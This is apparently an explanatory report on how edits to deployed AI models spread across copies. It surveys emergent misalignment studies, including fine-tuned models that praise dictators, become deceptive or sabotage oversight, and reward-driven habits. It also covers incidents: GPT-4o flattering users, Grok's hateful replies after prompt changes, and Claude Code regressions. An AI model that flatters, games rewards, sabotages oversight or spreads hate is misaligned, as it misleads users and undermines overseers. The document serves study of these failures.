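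How much conditional steering helps depends on the detector's errors and on how rare the problem is. Suppose 1% of a million conversations need correcting, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Then 9,000 conversations are steered correctly, 1,000 are missed, and 49,500 are steered needlessly. That is far better than steering 990,000 needlessly, but about 85% of the steered conversations still don't need it.

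The 1,000 missed conversations are unlikely to be random. All the copies share one detector, so if its training examples left out some form of the problem, it may miss that form in every copy.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the fine-tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes. Betley's team named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

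The researchers had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly meaning good intentions, and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it made sense but scored below 30 for alignment. Even after this fine-tuning, only a minority of answers were misaligned: 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

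A control experiment suggested that the apparent intention behind the insecure code mattered more than the code itself. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when users in the training examples requested the code for a computer security course.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with incorrect advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which makes harmful training data harder to catch by reading it. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model's answers, when the grader favoured wrong ones. In principle, a faulty grader could therefore cause emergent misalignment even if nobody wrote any bad examples. In a more realistic test, models that learned to cheat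 on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

### Why the effect spreads, and where it stops

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, and the training makes it more prominent. Wang and colleagues used a tool that splits activations into many features, and found one they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

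Nadaf tested the idea during training. In an untouched model of 14 billion parameters, he identified a small group of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Adding them to the untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. The original study's contrast between insecure code and the "educational" version did not reappear at this scale. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the educational version gave 4.5–8.0%.

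Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a switch in character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The farther away a prompt was, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data. Models that were only instructed to act out a malicious character showed no such pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect of the fine-tuning spreads outwards from the training examples, as it normally does.

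The two accounts are at least partly compatible, since a set of shared directions could be easier to activate on prompts near the training data. The distance result may be more useful to someone planning an edit, because they can use it to predict which inputs will change most. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and they could predict a fine-tuned model's scores on individual prompts from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

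Corrective edits can also affect copies differently, so a vector developed to correct one fine-tuned model could make another worse. Li and colleagues took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same base model that had been trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment in the medical model, while removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced it.

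Small features of the training data also matter. When Li and colleagues changed the format of the same content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples appeared to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths equalised, the models repeatedly became misaligned and realigned.

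The choice of model makes an even larger difference. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.565 in the most susceptible model to 0.001 in the least. Model size didn't explain the differences. The 0.001 result may partly reflect that model's unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method didn't change. The team also trained each model on each dataset only once. Even so, the same training data clearly doesn't have the same effect on different models.

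### Failures that standard questions miss

Developers rarely train a model only on bad examples, and a few are more likely to slip into a large set of good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Conditional misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry.

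The result was starker for insecure code, which the researchers mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions to train GPT-4o. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a Python template, which resembled the training data. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code.

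Further training on good examples can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and also got clean results on the standard questions, but prompts that resembled code still triggered misaligned answers. The earlier finding may be correct for the questions Wang and colleagues asked but overstate how much the training repaired.

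A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training data an instruction that makes the bad behaviour look permitted. This reduced misalignment under ordinary prompts, but the instruction itself then triggered it. Other system prompts with a similar form also triggered it, including some with the opposite meaning. A seemingly harmless change to a system prompt could therefore trigger misalignment that an earlier fine-tune had left in the weights.

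Even with a complete set of prompts, combining the results into one number can hide differences between models. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20, on the same scale from 0 to 1, in at least one kind of behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the standard questions, but their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18.

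### A new line among old instructions

A system prompt is much easier to read than weights, but adding a line to it can still have uneven effects, because the model processes that line together with all the others. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) looked for conflicts in the system prompts of the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). Claude Code's prompt was the longest, at 1,490 lines. Mason divided it into 56 blocks and found 21 places where blocks interfered with each other.

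Four of these were direct contradictions. The general instructions told the agent to use a to-do-list tool always and very frequently, but the instructions for saving finished code, or for submitting it to colleagues for review, told it never to use that tool. Every copy that reached the point of saving its work would encounter the contradiction, but a copy explaining a function or looking for a bug would not.

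Another thirteen were rules repeated in two or three places in slightly different words, such as the rule to read a file before changing it. These do no harm while the versions agree, but if somebody edits one and forgets the others, the agent will have two different rules for the same action.

The number of possible conflicts between blocks grows quickly as a prompt gets longer. Fifty-six blocks form 1,540 pairs, and a 57th block adds 56 more. Most pairs cover unrelated matters, but whoever adds a line has to know which pairs are related.

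Some conflicts between instructions depend on the length of the task. Gemini CLI's prompt required a one-sentence explanation before every tool call and also limited replies to fewer than three lines. An agent can follow both rules when it makes one tool call but not when it makes ten, so a tester who tried only short tasks could approve both rules.

When two instructions conflict, the model follows one or the other, depending on its training and on chance, without producing an error message. Replacing the model can therefore change which instruction is followed, even if the prompt stays the same. The prompt also changes. Between two versions of Claude Code that Mason compared, the prompt went from no sections to twelve, many tool descriptions moved elsewhere, and a new part about memory made up a quarter of the text. A line that worked well in the first version was surrounded by different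 text in the second.

Within a version, however, all users had the same text. Mason recorded 49 sessions over five days in March 2026, and only details of the working environment varied, such as the date and the current folder. Any contradiction in the prompt was therefore in every copy.

Mason analysed the text of the prompts, not the agents' behaviour, so some of these conflicts may have no practical effect. One person did all the labelling. In related experiments that Mason cites, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents and found that instruction files written by language models lowered the agents' success rate and raised their costs by 20–23%.

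### A better average with a failing subgroup

All these edits produce a distribution of effects, and its average can improve while part of the population gets much worse. Consider an accounting agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks, whatever their type. An edit raises this to 94% for most tasks but lowers it to 40% for those that involve foreign currencies, which make up 5% of the total. The overall success rate is then

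0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 91.3%

The company's dashboard shows the success rate rising from 90% to 91.3%. But for a customer whose work is 80% foreign currency, it falls from 90% to about 51%. The copies serving this customer run the same model with the same edit as all the others, and differ only in the tasks they receive.

Asking a second copy to repeat the work also becomes less useful on foreign-currency tasks, where the company needs it most. Even if the copies otherwise fail independently, two copies now both fail on 36% of these tasks, up from 1% before the edit.

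The subgroup also makes some days much worse than others. If a reporting deadline raises the share of foreign-currency tasks from 5% to 50% for one day, the success rate drops to 67%. With 1,000 tasks a day, failures rise from about 87 to 330. Before the edit, the same deadline would not have changed the success rate, because the agent handled both types of task equally well.

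## What happened when companies pushed an edit to everyone?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic published accounts of edits to their chatbots and agents that they had to reverse or repair. Some had passed every formal test, as had the accounting agent's edit that raised the average but failed on foreign currencies. Outsiders can check the dates and the behaviour against what users posted at the time, but they mostly depend on the companies' explanations for the causes.

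### A fine-tune that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a newly fine-tuned one, and it finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes.

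OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's replies. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that look safe separately can cause harm in combination, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the frank reply gets 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66, so training still favours frankness. At 40%, the scores are 0.64 and 0.72, and training favours flattery. Two changes that each move 20% of the weight towards pleasing users would look harmless alone, but together they would make training favour flattery. OpenAI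 had tested many small adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, partly through A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version and everyone else keeps the old one. It compared the groups on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. By these measures, people liked the new version. But the ratings had also been part of the training, so the test largely measured what the update had taught the model to produce. People also rate a reply when they read it, before acting on any bad advice in it. Adding more users to the test would have increased confidence in the wrong result without correcting either problem.

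OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good too. None of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Yet the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals were so different from the ones the company wanted.

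Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, but some said that this model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI has not published how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

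Users had little warning. The entry for 25 April in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that free users were back on the old version and paying users would hopefully follow that day, according to Fortune.

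Altman had also complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic. If he was right, the version that OpenAI restored may have had a milder form of the same fault.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X that replies when users tag it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the account's system prompt. Grok then began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a wrestling match, a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO's streaming service.

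When users pointed out that a reply was off topic, Grok would apologise and then return to the subject of South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Correcting it didn't help because the instruction remained in the prompt for every later reply.

The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI explained them only late the next day, after ignoring reporters' questions. The company said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process. xAI didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor replies around the clock.

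In a similar incident in February, an employee had added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could read the prompt and found the line, and xAI removed it. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should", xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). But The Decoder reports that in tests in April, Grok was still less willing to criticise the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have been using other methods, such as fine-tuning, which outsiders can't detect by reading a published prompt.

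The next failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that feeds into the Grok account and brought discarded instructions back into use. The following day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the account. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a more gradual stop, in which Grok stopped giving text answers that afternoon but kept producing images for a while.

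xAI's engineers removed instructions one at a time to see which ones caused the behaviour. They blamed a line that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and others that told it to reflect the tone of a post and reply like a human. In a hateful thread, Grok therefore reinforced the hate. A tester who tried the same instructions on friendly posts might have seen only livelier replies.

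xAI had also changed Grok's instructions on purpose, which complicates this explanation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding holiday weekend, the company's published prompt had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated (Fortune, 2025). The timing supports xAI's account, because the worst replies came the day after the code update. But both sets of instructions encouraged political incorrectness, and outsiders can't rule out that they combined to produce the replies.

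In New York Times tests described by The Decoder, xAI's intended edits had also moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse, but they described very different problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Businesses that used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, because all three changes were in the software around the model.

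On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change to users on screen and later made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default, so Anthropic's choice determined how most copies ran. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

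On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each change to a file. The new code was meant to delete the older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less information about why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

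Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When it later had its models review the faulty code, with the surrounding code for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

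On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a line to the system prompt to shorten its output. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed. On one evaluation, the length limits had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

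A loss of this size is easy to miss. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and an edit lowers this to 67%. If a company tests each version on a separate sample of 500 tasks, the measured difference has a standard error of about three percentage points, as large as the real loss. The company would need about 1,900 tasks per version for the loss to be twice the standard error. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the noise, but this helps only if the edit affects those kinds of tasks. A company that runs many evaluations should also expect an occasional drop by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation here because both models did worse.

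The dates help explain why the three problems were hard to separate. A user who took long breaks in late March experienced both the lower effort and the missing reasoning. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, that user's agent would have stayed forgetful for three more days, while someone who worked in short sessions would have seen a clear recovery. After six days with none of these faults, the length limits arrived together with a new model, and users could easily have blamed the model.

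InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) likewise notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the agent and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

The company had a similar problem the year before. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three separate infrastructure faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers between early August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers.

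### A reward for goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, set by a system prompt that described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI also trained its models to follow this prompt by rewarding suitably nerdy replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward signal tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. When the company later compared replies to the same tasks with and without these words, the replies with them scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

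The first clear evidence appeared in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, but this didn't seem alarming.

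After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, mentions of the creatures became common enough for OpenAI to investigate again. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses did. From these figures alone, the habit might have seemed mostly confined to that personality, and removing the Nerdy prompt might have seemed a complete solution.

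But during training, mentions had also risen by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy prompt. This happened because a personality of this kind has no weights of its own. It is text that the model reads, so training on it changes the weights that every user shares.

A simplified calculation shows how the habit can spread. Suppose part of the network has two inputs. The first is 1 whenever the model is explaining something, and the second is 1 only if the Nerdy prompt is present. A Nerdy explanation is x = (1, 1) and an ordinary one is x = (1, 0). The output is the model's tendency to use a creature as a metaphor. To raise the output for (1, 1), standard training changes both weights equally, for example by ΔW = (0.5, 0.5). The output changes by ΔW·x, so the tendency rises by 1 in Nerdy explanations and by 0.5 in ordinary ones, even though training never rewarded an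 ordinary explanation.

The change ΔW = (0, 1) would have had the same effect on Nerdy explanations and none on ordinary ones. But a reward that applies only to Nerdy replies scores both changes equally, so it doesn't steer training toward the one that leaves ordinary replies unaffected. To do that, OpenAI would also have had to score replies without the prompt and penalize unwanted creatures in them. The nearly equal relative rise suggests that much of the learning took place in parts of the network that Nerdy and ordinary replies share.

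The habit also reached later models through their training data. OpenAI fine-tunes models on some of the replies that its models write during training. After training rewarded mentions of goblins, more of these replies contained them, and a model fine-tuned on the replies became more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

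OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anybody found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI then gave its coding agent, Codex, an instruction that suppressed the habit in that product but left it in the model's weights. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

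Goblins do little harm, but emergent misalignment, which can follow narrow training on bad examples, also spreads beyond the situations in the training data. In the goblin case, the company hadn't trained the model on anything bad and was only trying to encourage a playful tone.

### Other reversals, up to late 2026

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT at the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The update also accidentally reduced thinking time at the Extended setting, which users choose when they want more reasoning. OpenAI corrected this 25 days later, on 4 February. It had acted much faster in June 2025, when it withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after release, after its automated monitoring detected more flagged content.

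A faulty edit can return after it has been rolled back. On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration update stopped an internal OpenAI service from retrieving user data. OpenAI (2026) reports that logins and other functions failed for some users of ChatGPT, Codex and the company's programming interface. Engineers restored the old configuration after about 51 minutes. But a bug in the deployment system kept them from properly blocking the faulty version, and an automated process installed it again about an hour and a half later. The second disruption lasted 34 minutes. This edit changed the servers, not the model's behaviour, but a bad prompt could return in the same way.

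Flattery also remained a problem long after the GPT-4o update. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that OpenAI changed GPT-6 on 29 October 2026 to make it more concise and less flattering. The edit applied to free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and people who had not signed in, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

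These cases can't show what share of edits go wrong, because companies seldom write reports about edits that worked. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and withdrew one because it flattered users. Those numbers don't give a failure rate of one in five, because the count leaves out minor updates and changes to the system prompt, and Altman's remark suggests that the withdrawn update wasn't the only one that flattered users.

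Companies have probably made many edits. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI's release notes list five updates to the tone or style of ChatGPT's everyday models and report no reversal of any of them. Many other edits never appear in such notes. In a review cited by Platformer, Drew Breunig found many "hotfixes" in Claude's 17,000-word system prompt, short passages that seem to correct problems discovered after release.

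The number of failures is just as uncertain. Most of these faults, such as flattery, hate speech, a forgetful agent and a strange word, became public because users could recognise them. If an edit made an agent's tax advice slightly worse, few customers would notice, and the company might never find out. The cases also include no faulty edits made with steering vectors. Anthropic did amplify a concept inside a public chatbot in 2024, but it intended the result, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

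| Edit | Who received it | What testing missed | How people noticed | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o fine-tune, April 2025 | ChatGPT users | Sycophancy; no launch test measured it | User feedback and internal monitoring | Prompt change after 2 days at full release; old weights restored about 2 days later |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | People tagging Grok on X | Whoever made the change bypassed review | Off-topic replies that users posted | A few hours |
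| Grok code update, July 2025 | People tagging Grok on X, with the worst effects in hateful threads | The return of discarded instructions | Offensive public replies | 16 hours until xAI disabled the account |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, March 2026 | Users on the default setting | How much users valued capability over speed | Complaints | 34 days |
| Claude Code reasoning history, March 2026 | Users returning after an hour's break | A bug that appeared only in resumed sessions | Complaints about forgetfulness | 15 days |
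| Claude Code length limits, April 2026 | All users of the new prompt | A 3% loss on one broader evaluation | Removing prompt lines one by one | 4 days |
| Reward for the Nerdy personality, 2025–2026 | All users of the affected models, but most visibly those who chose Nerdy | Spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt | Users and staff saw the same odd words repeatedly | About 4 months from first measurement to retiring Nerdy; the habit persisted in GPT-5.5 |

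## Can an edit that looks harmless in one agent do harm in many?

Users could see most of these faults in a single conversation. Other edits do harm that users can't see in any one conversation, because it depends on how many agents behave the same way. This can happen when agents share something, such as a road, a market or a set of conventions.

The public goods game shows how this can happen. Each of 64 agents has one unit of money, which it can keep for its user or pay into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all users. If every agent pays in, every user gets 2 units. Suppose a developer edits one agent to put its own user first, so it keeps its unit. Its user now gets 1 + 2 × 63/64 = 2.97 units, and each of the others loses only 0.03. A test of that agent alone would show a clear improvement. But if all 64 agents receive the edit, none pays in and every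 user gets 1 unit.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used this game and two similar ones. They had three language models write strategies, some with instructions to be selfish and others with instructions to serve the group. Simulated users then tended to copy the settings of users who had earned more. In larger groups, the population ended up with mostly selfish agents and low earnings. Willis and colleagues also mention a real case in which AI crawlers competing to download training data overloaded small code-hosting websites and took some of them offline.

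### A warning that filled one road

A single added sentence can have a similar effect, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found with 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Every morning each copy chose one of two identical roads to work. If n of the N commuters choose a road, the journey on it takes

20 + 80n/N minutes

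An even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey. Each agent knew these rules and its own roads and travel times from the previous five days, but not what the others were choosing. Its prompt also asked it to consider how other drivers might react. The researchers varied only the traffic message that all the agents received, and ran ten 60-round games with each version of the message.

| Message to all 50 agents | Typical travel time | What the agents did |
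|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all changed roads every morning |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | About two thirds changed roads every morning |
| A tip naming yesterday's less-crowded road | 64 minutes | Split fairly evenly |
| The same tip and a warning | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road |

The agents were warned that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Staying away is a sensible response for one agent, because if 40 of the 50 drivers follow the tip, the recommended road takes 84 minutes and the other takes 36. But all 50 agents received the warning and nearly all stayed away, so the recommended road was almost empty.

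The agents did not learn from the result. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a journey on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and any one agent could have cut this to 26.4 by switching alone. Hardly any switched, even when the researchers extended the game to 100 rounds. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though these reasons may not reflect how the model made its choice.

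The warning cancelled the benefit of the tip but didn't make traffic worse than no message at all. Without any message, the agents remembered which road had been slow and switched almost in unison, so the jam moved from one road to the other. Adding accurate travel times from the previous day to the plain tip also did harm, lengthening the typical journey from 64 to 80 minutes.

### A trial on a few agents

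Ezaki and colleagues also gave the warning to only some agents in groups of 20, while the rest received the previous day's travel times. The median travel time was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. A company that tried the warning on five agents would have seen the median journey shorten by six minutes, but giving it to all 20 would have made the median 24 minutes longer than before the trial. This reversal is a serious problem for staged rollouts.

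The reason is that the two messages cause opposite mistakes. About 70% of agents that see only travel times choose the road that was less crowded the day before, which is too many. Only about 4% of warned agents choose it. If w is the share of agents warned, and each group keeps its habits, the share choosing that road is

0.7(1 − w) + 0.04w

This equals one half when w is about 0.3. Up to that point the warned agents offset the others' mistake, but beyond it they create a larger mistake. The calculation predicts a more even split near the best point than the researchers observed, so it explains the shape of the results better than the exact figures.

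Withdrawing the warning didn't help immediately either. In the game with 50 agents, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times after 30 rounds. In the next round, 96–100% of the agents chose the road that had been less crowded, and the jam moved with them. Average travel time then fell to 67–74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50.

### Other models and human drivers

The effect was much weaker in two other companies' models. The warning lengthened journeys by about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither settled on one road. An identity for the average travel time explains why:

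average time = 60 + 160[(f̄ − ½)² + Var(f)]

Here f is the share of agents that choose yesterday's less-crowded road in a given round, and f̄ is its average over the rounds. Drivers lose time when f̄ is far from a half or when f swings from round to round. The warning moved f̄ further from a half in both models, which added 12.5 minutes with Claude and 10.7 with Gemini. But it also made f steadier, which saved 9.8 minutes with Claude and 5.4 with Gemini.

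Reasoning before each choice helped GPT-5.4 mini. With the warning in place, journeys averaged 70 to 75 minutes at low or medium reasoning effort, compared with 91.5 minutes without reasoning. But copies of the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning effort, crowded onto one road even with the plain tip, and their journeys took about 92 minutes. So a developer can't assume that a newer model or more reasoning will solve the problem.

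People coped easily in an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, which put 240 participants in twelve groups of 20 and paid them more for shorter journeys. Travel times averaged 62.0 minutes with yesterday's times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, about what 20 people tossing coins would achieve. Some participants consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, so their choices largely balanced. Of 100 GPT agents given the warning, 98 followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of rounds. The variety among people is a plausible reason for the difference, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

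### Who bears the cost

The researchers then put people and GPT agents on the same roads, in 24 groups of 20, and gave everyone the tip and warning.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Group average | People's average | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes |

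With ten agents, the group average was close to the ideal of 60 minutes, although the agents' journeys took nine minutes longer than the people's. With 15 agents, all of them chose the same road in 80% of the rounds analysed. A road with 15 of the 20 drivers takes 80 minutes and the other takes 40, so the five people could do little except take the faster road.

Participants found it through experience. In the groups with 15 agents, the share of people following the tip rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. They had only a vague idea of how many agents they were adapting to. In groups with five agents, participants guessed on average that 63% of the drivers were AI, when the true figure was 25%.

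If real agents behaved like this, a uniform edit would mainly harm the people whose agents received it, while people who decided for themselves would gain. The researchers did not fully randomise the comparison between groups, because they first filled the groups with fewer agents, which needed more participants.

### Traders who share a mistake

In the two-road game, avoiding the recommended road is a mistake only because so many agents do it. Other responses are wrong even in a single copy, but do little damage until many copies act on them at once. Ross and colleagues simulated this in a market with one asset. Their work on the risk floor shows why adding more traders can't average out a shared error.

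The researchers first tested whether different models trade alike for reasons unrelated to an asset's true value. Seven models each responded to 64 market situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how its trades depended on the gap and removed that part. They then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was stronger in pairs with higher scores on general capability tests. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference (p = 0.39 or 0.28, depending on the test used to measure capability).

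This is weak evidence that the company doesn't matter. The models that Ross and colleagues list come from four companies, two from each, so only about three of the 21 pairs could have come from the same company. The pairs also reuse the same seven models, so the result for capability is less certain than it would be with 21 independent observations.

The simulated market ran for 100 rounds. The asset was worth $100 at first, then $120, then $90. Copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random, and in each round the price changed by

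δ × (units bought − units sold)/N

where N is the number of traders and δ is the sensitivity of the price to orders. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. When the agents had accurate information, this error fell steadily as they replaced noise traders. Uniform behaviour was useful here, because all the copies pushed the price in the right direction.

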